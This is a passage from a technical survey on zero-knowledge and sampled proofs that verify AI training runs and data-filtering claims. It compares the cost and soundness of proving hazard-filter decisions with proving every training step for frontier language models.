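For some simple models, a proof about the final weights can show what data produced them. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, do this for models with a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any point where the gradient is zero is a minimum. Adding a common penalty on large weights, (λ/2)·‖w‖², ensures that there is only one minimum, w*. It also ensures that the gradient grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from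 w*, so

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖gradient at w‖ / λ

The developer commits to its weights and data, then agrees with the auditor on the loss function, λ and a maximum distance ε. It proves that the right-hand side is at most ε. Neither party needs to know w*, and the proof doesn't depend on how the developer found the weights.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, its dataset contains only the number 4, and λ is 1. The loss is ½(w − 4)² + ½w², and its gradient is 2w − 4, which is zero at w = 2. If the developer releases w = 2.1, the gradient is 0.2, which proves that the weight is at most 0.2 from the optimum. The true distance is 0.1. If the developer had secretly trained on the number 10 as well, the best weight for both numbers would be about 4.67. The gradient for the committed data at that weight is 5.33, so the proof would fail for any reasonable ε.

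This is strong evidence for an exclusion claim. Even if the developer used other data during training, the final weights are almost the same as those the committed data alone would give. With a filter proof for the same data, the auditor would not need a proof of any training step.

Tan and colleagues mainly worried about a developer who tries many random seeds and keeps the model it likes best. With 1,000 seeds, they could change up to 13.5 percent of a logistic regression model's confident predictions (those with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55). When they instead tried 1,000 random models within a distance of 0.01 of the optimum, no confident prediction changed.

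Rounding could make the gradient look smaller than it is, so the prover stores each number as a range that is certain to contain the true value. It then uses the top of the final range, so a model whose gradient is too large can't pass, though one whose gradient is small enough might fail.

Tan and colleagues compared their proof with a proof of training that covers 1,000 passes through the data. Theirs needs up to 246 times fewer AND gates, the basic unit of work in the proof system they used. They estimate that in a system based on arithmetic, their proof would need only 3.7 to 4.6 times fewer multiplications, because the ranges take a lot of computation to handle. Proving took from 13 minutes for 30,162 records with 44 features to 4.9 hours for 246,013 records with 121 features. In every case, the proved distance was below 0.01.

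The method doesn't extend to deep networks because their losses are not convex. For example, if a model predicts w₁·w₂·x, with x = 1 and a correct answer of 6, the weights (2, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 6) all give the right answer, so there is no single optimum to be close to. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the model predicts 0. A small gradient therefore reveals little about the weights, and no fixed penalty makes this loss convex everywhere. Developers also usually stop pretraining a language model while its loss is still falling, so the weights aren't at even a local minimum. Tan and colleagues mention research that rewrites some neural networks as convex problems, but they accept that their technique cannot apply to networks like the one Kaizen was tested on.

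### A signature on the dataset

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, aim to show that a language model's answer comes from a model trained on approved data, such as a hospital's records. An authority builds a hash tree over the dataset and signs its root together with a description of the contents. The provider (the developer, in this case) checks the signature, fine-tunes a base model, and commits to the signature, the signed description, the base weights and the change in each layer's weights. When a user asks a question, the provider returns an answer and proves four things:

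- The authority signed the committed description of the dataset.
- For each layer, a committed number is the inner product of the weight change and a challenge vector, which the provider derives by hashing the random values in its commitments.
- The weight change is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights.
- A hash ties the dataset's description to the user's question and the answer.

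None of these four statements shows that the provider trained on the dataset. Suppose the base weights are (1, 2), the final weights are (4, 6) and the challenge vector is (2, 5). The weight change is (3, 4), and its inner product with the challenge vector is 3·2 + 4·5 = 26. The result is 26 whether the provider trained on the hospital's records, trained on something else or made up the final weights. A provider could obtain a signed dataset, never use it, and still produce valid proofs. The four statements also don't show that the committed model produced the answer, which would require a proof of inference.

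Namazi and colleagues say that a valid proof implies the dataset influenced the model, but their formal definition of soundness is much narrower. Under that definition, a proof is forged only if it relies on a description that the authority never signed.

The reported speeds should also be read with caution. For a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, proving took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32 layers on a MacBook Air, and checking took up to 1.06 seconds. A later version of the paper puts the total at under 3.3 seconds for models with up to 8 billion parameters. But the original version gives the same times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets with 8 layers each. Another table in it lists a proving time of 122 seconds. It also reports about 10,000 constraints for 800,000 parameters, although an ordinary inner product over that many weights would need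 about 800,000 multiplications.

Even if ZKPROV were repaired so that it proved the provider had used the signed dataset, it would not support an exclusion claim, because the provider could have used other data too. To rule that out, the provider would have to account for every change to the weights, as in a full proof of training. The signature could still replace the filter proof if the authority checked the dataset for hazardous text before signing it. But the provider would then have to show the authority its data, which a zero-knowledge proof is meant to avoid.

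## A blueprint for sampled proofs of frontier pretraining

A proof about a finished deep network can't rule out undeclared training data, so an auditor who wants that assurance has to examine the training steps. Proving every step would take far too much computation. In tests by Xia and colleagues, proving one VeriLoRA fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running the step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to every step during training and later prove only a random sample.

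Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published this design in June 2026. It covers dense pretraining, in which every token uses all of the model's weights. They estimate that it would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system. They fully measured only one part of the training overhead, the slowdown from making training repeatable, which was 1.6 to 8.2 percent for Llama 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The other costs are estimates, mostly for Llama 3.1 405B and an assumed training budget of $100 million.

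### Commit first, prove later

Before training, the developer would publish a single hash covering the dataset's Merkle root, the initial weights' Merkle root and a specification of one training step. The specification, which stays private, lists every operation, the number formats, the order of the data and the communication between GPUs. To tie the specification to the software that actually runs, the auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer trains for one step on them and proves that step in full.

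During training, the GPUs would compute Merkle roots for six arrays in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The developer links these roots into a chain of hashes. Meanwhile, the auditor commits to a secret random seed. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs its last hash and then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The developer therefore can't know in advance which parts of the record it could safely falsify.

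To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the weights from the chosen step, reruns the step on its GPUs and passes the intermediate values to a zkVM. The program in the zkVM checks that the values match the committed roots and recomputes only the sampled entries instead of the whole step.

Reloading the weights requires a lot of storage. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps take 81 terabytes, which the cost estimate treats as negligible. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81 petabytes, and checking the optimiser requires storing its running averages too. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and rerun the training from them, or divide the run into short windows and check each one before deleting its data.

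### An independent record of the run

With hashes alone, a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The design therefore needs evidence that the developer doesn't produce. A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, which constantly exchange activations and gradients. An auditor could install a passive device, called a tap, on the cables between servers, and the tap would hash this traffic. If a sampled value crossed the network, the proof would show that the same value appears in both the developer's commitment and the tap's.

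Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that uses programmable network cards with signed firmware. Developers could deploy it sooner, but the auditor would have to trust the card's manufacturer. Neither version covers the traffic between GPUs inside a server.

The tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and the auditor would need to know which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. NVIDIA's communication library has no stable public format, and its byte layout changes with its settings. Xia and colleagues say they know of no published design that commits to a model's data as it crosses the network.

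*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes combining network taps with random samples from committed records. It tentatively recommends evaluating the evidence in isolated computing environments, with zero-knowledge proofs as the second choice if they mature enough.

### Making training repeatable

A rerun has to match the committed hashes bit for bit. Ordinary GPU training doesn't guarantee this because the order of floating-point additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits. Adding 4 to 100 gives 104, which rounds to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 100 + 8 rounds to 110. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, which can finish in a different order on each run.

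Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of fixing the order on eight H100 GPUs:

| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes 23 to 82 percent longer in its repeatable form. The slowdown grows with sequence length, and Beam's pretraining sequences were twice as long as the longest in the test. However, attention usually takes a smaller share of the work in larger models, so Beam's slowdown may be larger or smaller than the figures for Llama 7B.

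The test also left out tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix products between the GPUs in a server. The fast way of adding up the pieces isn't repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes, and the repeatable alternatives lose 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a new repeatable routine, which they expect could match the usual speed.

Another problem is that GPUs occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. An honest developer could fail a check because of such an error, and a dishonest one could blame its tampering on the hardware.

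### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's floating-point operations directly, instead of converting the calculation to fixed-point arithmetic. They would use zkVM precompiles designed for each operation. Frontier training typically uses 16-bit (BF16) inputs and keeps running sums in 32-bit (FP32) format.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (its significant digits), all of which are integers that a finite field can represent. In BF16, 1.5 is 192/2⁷ and 1.25 is 160/2⁷. To multiply them, the prover multiplies 192 by 160 to get 30,720 and adds the exponents, which gives 30,720/2¹⁴, or 1.875. To add this to the running sum, the prover aligns the two exponents, adds the mantissas and proves that it rounded correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition,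 with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Activation functions are simpler because a lookup table can list the result for each of BF16's 65,536 possible values.

The precompile must match the GPU bit for bit, or honest developers would fail the check. This is difficult because GPUs round differently and add in different orders. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) says that NVIDIA and Google both sum BF16 inputs in FP32 by convention, but that their hardware is not otherwise bit-identical. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, used test inputs to determine how NVIDIA's matrix units round and how much precision they keep. They found that a consumer GPU, the RTX-3060, behaves identically to the A100. Each GPU design may still need its own precompile. The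 estimate of 90 constraints also assumes standard rounding at every addition.

### Why a quick check of a matrix product fails

With exact arithmetic, an auditor can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a matrix product C = A·B much faster than by recomputing it. The auditor picks a random vector r and tests whether A·(B·r) equals C·r. This takes three matrix-vector products, and an incorrect C almost always fails the test.

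Rounding can also make a correct C fail. In the sumcheck example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose r is (2, 3) and every result is rounded to two significant digits. Then B·r is (28, 38), and the second entry of A·(B·r) is 3·28 + 4·38, or 84 + 152. The 152 rounds to 150, and the sum of 234 rounds to 230. The second entry of C·r is 43·2 + 50·3, or 86 + 150. That sum is 236, which rounds to 240 and doesn't match the 230.

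The auditor could accept small differences, but a false C might then pass. If the developer changed the 50 in C to 51, the right side would be 86 + 153. The 153 rounds to 150, so the result is still 240, and a tolerance wide enough to accept the correct matrix would also accept the forged one.

Proving the arithmetic would still take a lot of computation if the floating-point numbers were converted to exact integers. The integers would be too large for the zkVM's 31-bit field, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that handling them in pieces would multiply the computation for each operation by about 121. The exact product would also differ from the GPU's rounded one, so the prover would have to account for the rounding separately.

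*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of sumcheck that tolerates rounding. The auditor accepts g(0) + g(1) if it is within a tolerance δ of the claimed value, whereas the exact protocol requires the two to be equal. A cheating prover could therefore start with a large error and shrink it a little in each round until it fits within δ. Bitan and colleagues prove that this rarely works if the original error is far larger than δ.

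The required gap is very large. For the inner product of two vectors with about a billion entries each, the auditor has at least an even chance of catching an error 2¹¹¹ times as large as δ. The error has to be 2²²⁷ times as large as δ for the chance of missing it to fall below one in a billion. An FP32 number has only 24 significant bits, so the prover would have to redo the calculation at much higher precision than the GPU used. The gap would be smaller for Llama, whose rows have far fewer than a billion entries.

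Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a method of this kind could reduce the computation in the most demanding part of their proof by a factor of 10 to 100. But Bitan and colleagues haven't yet implemented their protocol or extended it to GKR, which links the layers of a network. The protocol also needs a polynomial commitment that remains secure when values are only approximate. Even a working version would show only that each result was close to correct. As with Akgül and colleagues' tolerance, a developer might use that leeway at every step to move the weights a long way.

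### How many entries to sample

Without a quick check, the auditor has to test individual entries of each matrix product. Each entry is the dot product of one row and one column, so the zkVM can recompute it by adding the terms in the same order as the GPU and compare the results bit for bit.

Suppose a developer has falsified a fraction f of the entries. One random sample misses the false entries with probability 1 − f, and k independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. To keep this below a target τ, the auditor needs

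k ≥ ln(1/τ) / (−ln(1 − f)) ≈ ln(1/τ) / f

The approximation holds because −ln(1 − f) is close to f when f is small. For f = 1 percent and τ = 10⁻²⁰, ln(1/τ) is 46.05, so k is 4,605. The number of samples k depends on the fraction of the matrix that is false, not on the matrix's size. For f = 0.1 percent, the auditor needs ten times as many samples.

Attention gets weaker protection because GPUs compute it in one fused operation and don't store the intermediate values, so the proof has to recompute much more for each sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore use only 500 samples for attention. If 1 percent of attention outputs were false, 500 samples would have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing them all.

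### The estimated cost of one step

The table shows the estimated number of constraints for the forward and backward passes of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Part of the layer | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Four matrix products around attention | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Attention | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Three feed-forward matrix products | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Feed-forward activation | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |

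The model has 126 layers, so a full step takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At an assumed speed of one million constraints per second on each GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours, which would cost about $14,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Proving every entry of just one of the attention products in the forward pass would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, nearly twice as many as the whole sampled step.

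However, the estimate is for a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Each entry in a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so larger batches take more constraints to check. Beam's batches averaged about 50 million tokens. At that size, checking 4,605 entries in the gradient of one weight matrix would take about 2 × 10¹³ constraints, almost as many as the estimate for the whole step. Llama 3.1 405B has 882 such matrices in its layers, so a full-step proof would cost about $10 million instead of $14,000.

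The developer might avoid this by committing to the partial sum from each GPU, so the auditor could check a sample of these instead of the whole sum. But the auditor would then be more likely to miss false contributions from a few GPUs. The published estimates don't cover this case, and all the challenge costs below depend on the smaller batch.

An auditor doesn't have to check every part of each sampled step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest the following mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

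| Check | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| Full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | | | $326,000 |

This is 0.33 percent of the assumed training budget. The many small checks would work well against a developer that falsifies most of the record for each bad step, but they are much weaker against one that falsifies a single operation. If a developer did the latter in 1 percent of its steps and the auditor spread the checks evenly, the auditor would catch it only about one time in six, mostly through the ten full-step proofs.

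Running 1,000 full-step checks would cost about $14 million and lower the probability of missing such a developer to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

### Claims about the data

The developer can also commit to claims about the run before it starts, such as a limit on total compute or on the share of documents that a public classifier flags. Each step proof then checks that the run has stayed within the limits.

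For a claim about data, the auditor samples documents from the committed dataset. The developer proves that each one belongs to the dataset and runs the classifier on it inside the proof. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the whole dataset can differ from the sample. With n random documents, the probability that the true flagged share exceeds the share in the sample by ε or more is at most

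e^(−2nε²)

For 99 percent confidence and a margin of 1 percentage point, the auditor needs to sample about 23,000 documents. But 1 percent of a frontier corpus can be more than 100 billion tokens, so a claim about hazardous data needs a much smaller margin. A margin of 0.01 percentage points would take about 230 million documents.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't estimate how much computation running the classifier would take. At 90 constraints per multiplication, a full proof of ModernBERT-Large in floating point would take about ten GPU-hours per token. An integer classifier and a specialised inference prover would take far less computation.

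The estimated cost of verifying a claim depends heavily on its subject. Verifying a limit on compute might take only $15,000 to $25,000 of proofs, because a larger model or a longer run leaves obvious traces. For example, wider layers don't fit the committed shapes, and extra steps add network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that hazardous content hidden within the committed data leaves no such traces. They expect claims about data content to need closer to 500 random challenges, and estimate that 500 to 1,000 would cost $7 million to $14 million, or 7 to 14 percent of the training budget, on top of the training overhead.

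### Finding undeclared training data

Sampling works well when a developer uses a lot of undeclared data. If it trains on α times as much data as it declared, a fraction 1 − 1/α of its steps use text from outside the committed dataset. An auditor who opens the inputs of Q random steps finds at least one such step with probability 1 − α^(−Q). If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, opening seven steps is enough, because the probability of finding no undeclared text is 1/2⁷, or less than 1 percent.

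The table extends this to smaller violations. The last row is for a run as long as Beam's, which had about 473,000 steps.

| Undeclared data | Share of steps affected | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the declared amount in total | 90% | 2 |
| Twice the declared amount in total | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 times the declared amount in total | 9.1% | 49 |
| Data in one step in 100 | 1% | 459 |
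| Data in one step in 10,000 | 0.01% | about 46,000 |
| Data in a single step | 0.0002% | about 468,000 |

The small violations matter most for a hazard claim. In a run like Beam's, 0.01 percent of steps is about 47 steps, or 2.4 billion tokens. If each of the 15,231 papers behind the Deep Ignorance blocklist had 10,000 tokens, a developer could train on all of them in about three steps. An auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would have less than a 1 percent chance of picking any of the three.

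Spreading the papers thinly across batches would be riskier for the developer. A batch of 50 million tokens contains about 3,000 of Beam's sequences. If the developer replaced one sequence in every batch and committed to the text it actually used, a check of 4,605 random input positions would find the replacement about 78 percent of the time. Every step would contain undeclared text, so a few checks would be enough.

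A developer could also pass a check of the opened inputs by committing to approved documents and then falsifying a later part of the step, such as the weight update. In the extreme case, it could use a single falsified step to swap in weights it had trained elsewhere on hazardous text. Catching this requires checking the whole step. At $12 each, 46,000 simple checks would cost about $550,000, but the same number of full-step proofs would cost about $640 million, more than six times the training budget.

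Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who samples k of T steps catches a single bad step with a probability of about k/T, and they describe the protocol as "detection-grade" rather than cryptographically certain. Proving every step recursively would provide that certainty, but it would bring back much of the computation that sampling was meant to avoid.

The protocol also doesn't show that the committed initial weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a proof of this to a later version.

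### Missing parts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a transformer with one million parameters whose proved gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

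The design also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Several of the largest open models work this way. A small part of the network, the router, chooses the experts for each token, so the specification can't fix the sequence of operations in advance. The developer would have to commit to every choice and prove that the router gave those experts the highest scores, with a fixed rule for ties. The choices also change which data travels between servers, which makes the tap's record harder to interpret.

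The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model's attempts at tasks don't exist when the run begins. The developer would have to prove that the model generated each attempt from a committed random seed and that the reward was correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can check the answers. If the reward comes from another trained model, the developer would also have to prove that model's training.

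### Related systems and follow-up work

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that also records every step and checks a random sample. A program on the developer's machine stores short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data at each update, then reruns the sampled updates to check that the results match. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, checking 1 percent of updates slowed training by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. The system almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

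If the system checks a fixed share of updates, its chance of detecting bad steps depends on how many there are, not on their share of the run. Checking 1 percent of updates would catch at least one of 47 bad steps about 38 percent of the time, and would catch a single bad step 1 percent of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design produces a zero-knowledge proof of each sampled step. The working version of Training Witnesses instead relies on obfuscated code, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate. A zkVM could replace this code in principle, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for speed. The person checking the record also needs the model's full initial state.

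Committing to intermediate values may add more overhead than the 0.5 to 1.5 percent that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for the hashing. Xia and colleagues describe another working system, used for fine-tuning, that commits to the values between blocks of layers and later reruns sampled blocks in trusted hardware. It adds 11 to 36 percent to training time and, for a 14-billion-parameter model, stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 samples. Part of this overhead may come from storing the values, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design avoids by recomputing them. Xia and colleagues list two open questions: how much overhead continuous commitments add, and what detection guarantees a given sampling rate provides.

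Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant for one of the design's three authors to develop and attack such protocols while a separate team builds prototypes. The first goal is to prove limits on pretraining compute, not claims about data. The most likely failure is that the applicant finds only secure protocols that are too expensive, or affordable ones that a developer could cheat.

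## Proving the filter compared with proving the run

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15 trillion tokens, proving the hazard filter on every document the developer kept would probably cost $0.7 million to $11 million. Proving every training step would cost at least $6 billion, even with a training prover as efficient as today's best inference provers, which nobody has built. The filter proof is therefore roughly 500 to 14,000 times cheaper.

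### What each system proves

The table lists the main options. Xia and colleagues warn against directly comparing the resource requirements of such systems, because the systems differ in security level, number format, input length and hardware.

| System | Statement proved | Largest model (parameters) | Arithmetic | Cost | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String search in a zkVM | A document has too few blocklist terms to need the classifier | None | Processor instructions | $21 to $420 per billion tokens (estimate) | Whether training used the document |
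| Sable | A committed model produced an output | 32.5 billion | Integer | 253 s for 16,384 tokens | How the model was trained |
| FlashProve | A committed model produced an output | 400.7 billion (16.2 billion per token) | Integer | 223 s for 24,576 tokens | How the model was trained |
| zkLLMPoT | A committed model gets a certain score on the auditor's text | 13 billion | Fixed-point | 131 s for 512 tokens (estimate) | Training data and training steps |
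| ZkAudit | Training used only committed data | 3.5 million | Fixed-point | 47.5 to 328 s per image | What the data contains, until an auditor asks |
| Kaizen | Every gradient step was correct | 10 million | Fixed-point | 15 to 22 minutes per step | Whether the data passed a filter |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion | Fixed-point | 249 s per sample | The dataset, the other steps and the base model |
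| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A fine-tuning run used only a committed dataset | Not named | Fixed-point | 16.8 s per step | The base model, and perhaps its frozen layers |
| Sampled pretraining (design only) | Randomly chosen steps were correct | 405 billion | The GPU's floating point | $14,000 per full step (estimate) | All other steps |

The filter proof is also closer to what existing systems can do. It requires proving a forward pass through a classifier with 395 million parameters, and Sable has already done this for a model 82 times as large. Proofs of full training have only reached models with about 12 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than 30,000 times as many.

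### The cost relative to training

Let N be the number of parameters in the trained model and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations. A classifier with n parameters takes about 2n operations per token, and it reads only a share φ of the tokens because the blocklist clears the rest. If proving costs κ times as much as running, the filter proof costs 2κnφD. Dividing this by the cost of training gives

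2κnφD / 6ND = κnφ / 3N

On the same scale, the compute needed to prove the whole run is κ. If both provers have the same overhead, the filter proof takes nφ/3N times as much compute as the run proof, whatever κ is. For ModernBERT-Large and a 405-billion-parameter model, this ratio is about 1/3,000 if the classifier processes every token. With the Deep Ignorance blocklist, which escalates about 18 percent of the tokens (8.4 percent of documents) to the classifier, the ratio is about 1/17,000.

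The overheads of 41 to 93 given earlier for Sable and FlashProve are too low to use as κ here, as is the range of 70 to 95 for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). These figures compare proving with particular serving software, which may use a GPU less efficiently than training does. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds, while a fast standard system reads that many tokens in 0.46 seconds, so the overhead is about 200.

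Training speed is a more suitable baseline. The H100s that O'Brien and colleagues used performed 558 trillion operations per second, so the two operations for one parameter and one token took 0.0036 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). According to Solberg, Sable needs between 0.48 and 6.27 picoseconds to prove them, depending on the model and the batch, and FlashProve needs 0.56. Sable ran on a different GPU, but the two GPUs are about equal in Solberg's cost model. These times put κ between about 130 and 1,750.

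A small classifier probably falls in the upper part of this range. A prover spends much of its work on intermediate values, and their number is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the length of each token's vector. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, while ModernBERT-Large has 28 layers and vectors of 1,024. The classifier therefore has 82 times fewer parameters but only about 11 times fewer intermediate values. If proving time is proportional to the number of intermediate values, Sable would need about 1.35 milliseconds per token for ModernBERT-Large, and κ would be about 1,000.

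The next table shows the cost of the classifier proof relative to training a 405-billion-parameter model, with n rounded to 0.4 billion.

| κ | Basis | φ = 8.4% | φ = 18% | φ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Sable's best rate | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | Estimate for ModernBERT-Large | 2.8% | 5.9% | 33% |
| 1,750 | Sable's worst rate | 4.8% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | Close to zkLLM's rate | 28% | 59% | 3.3 times |
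| 500,000 | Older estimate for training proofs | 14 times | 30 times | 165 times |

The last row uses a figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues on verifying international AI agreements. At that overhead, even the filter proof would cost many times more than training. Recent GPU provers have made the filter proof affordable, but a prover that runs on ordinary processors could still have a similar overhead. Gailly and colleagues proved 86 tokens per minute for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. That is about 2,600 picoseconds per parameter per token, or 700,000 times as long as an H100 takes to run the same operations, although an ordinary server costs less per hour.

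### Why larger models make the filter proof relatively cheaper

The number of tokens cancels out of the formula because the compute for training and for filtering both grow in proportion to the text, but only training compute also grows with model size. Training a model ten times as large on the same corpus takes about ten times as much compute, while the filter proof takes no more than before. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suggest that filtering may take a smaller share of compute for larger models.

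The classifier proof would cost between 30 and nearly 400 percent as much as training for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and between 0.8 and 10 percent as much for a 405-billion-parameter model.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters each token uses, because that number determines the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. The classifier proof would cost between 10 and 130 percent as much as training Kimi K2, a far higher percentage than for a dense model with a trillion parameters.

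The advantage also shrinks if the classifier grows with the model. If a developer used a 32.5-billion-parameter language model as its filter, proving it on 18 percent of the tokens would take 65 to 100 percent as much computation as training the 405-billion-parameter model. This is another reason to use a large model only for labelling, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### The price for a whole corpus

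The formula leaves out tokenising, searching for blocklist terms and hashing the documents. The cost of these steps depends on the amount of text, not on the classifier. The table includes them, using the zkVM speeds given earlier and assuming four bytes per token and $2.50 per GPU-hour. The last row assumes a training prover that matches Sable's speed on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Work to prove | GPU-hours, 1 trillion tokens | Cost, 1 trillion tokens | GPU-hours, 15 trillion tokens | Cost, 15 trillion tokens |
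|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text processing | 8,500–170,000 | $21,000–$420,000 | 130,000–2.5 million | $320,000–$6.3 million |
| Classifier on 18% of tokens | 9,500–120,000 | $24,000–$310,000 | 140,000–1.9 million | $360,000–$4.6 million |
| Whole two-stage filter | 18,000–290,000 | $45,000–$730,000 | 270,000–4.4 million | $670,000–$11 million |
| Text processing and classifier on all tokens | 61,000–860,000 | $150,000–$2.1 million | 920,000–13 million | $2.3–$32 million |
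| Every training step, 405 billion parameters | 160–250 million | $410–$630 million | 2.4–3.8 billion | $6.1–$9.5 billion |

The larger corpus is about the size of the one used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put that training run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies 15.6 trillion tokens. They assume a training budget of $100 million, and the two-stage filter proof would cost 0.7 to 11 percent of that. The classifier's part of the proof would cost 0.4 to 4.6 percent of the budget, about half the share the formula gives. The formula gives a larger share because it includes only the GPU time for training, which would cost about $45 million at the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved.

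Developers can prove the filtering of each document separately, so they can spread the work over as many machines as they have. On the 16,384 GPUs used for Llama 3.1 405B, proving the filtering of 15 trillion tokens would take between 16 hours and 11 days.

Three other factors could change these prices:

- Repeated text lowers the cost. With as much repetition as in Beam's pretraining, the filter proof would cost about 42 percent less.
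- Combining the proofs raises the cost. At the size of Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, the classifier proofs for the larger corpus would take up about 41 petabytes, and checking them would take 1.2 million hours on one processor core. Solberg estimates that a first layer of recursion would add about 10 percent to proving time.
- A change to the filter requires new proofs. If the developer adds terms to the blocklist after proving the corpus, it has to search every document again.

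A developer that filters with the blocklist alone would pay only for text processing, or $320,000 to $6.3 million for 15 trillion tokens.

### Checking a sample of filter decisions

An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of documents instead of the whole corpus. If one retained document in a million violates the filter, the sampling rule used for training steps implies that the auditor needs to sample about 4.6 million documents for a 99 percent chance of finding a violation. Documents in the Deep Ignorance pretraining corpus average 1,220 tokens, so the sample would contain about 5.6 billion tokens. Proving the two-stage filter on this sample would cost between $250 and $4,100, whatever the size of the corpus. If the filter had no blocklist and every document needed the classifier, the proof would cost between $860 and $12,000.

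However, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 12.3 billion documents of this length, so a rate of one in a million would still mean about 12,300 violations. The table shows what happens when there are fewer.

| Violating documents | Share of corpus to check for 99% detection | Documents to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,300 | 0.04% | 4.6 million | $250–$4,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 57 million | $3,100–$50,000 |
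| 100 | 4.5% | 550 million | $30,000–$490,000 |
| 10 | 37% | 4.5 billion | $250,000–$4.0 million |
| 1 | 99% | 12 billion | $670,000–$11 million |

Sampling works well for detecting a broken or disabled filter, which would let through thousands of documents, but poorly for finding a few detailed weapons protocols. To find one of ten violating documents, the auditor has to check more than a third of the corpus. Full coverage requires less than three times as much checking and removes the sampling error, leaving only the chance of a forged proof. Solberg puts that chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ per proof for Sable's interactive protocol, or about 2⁻⁷³ across a billion proofs.

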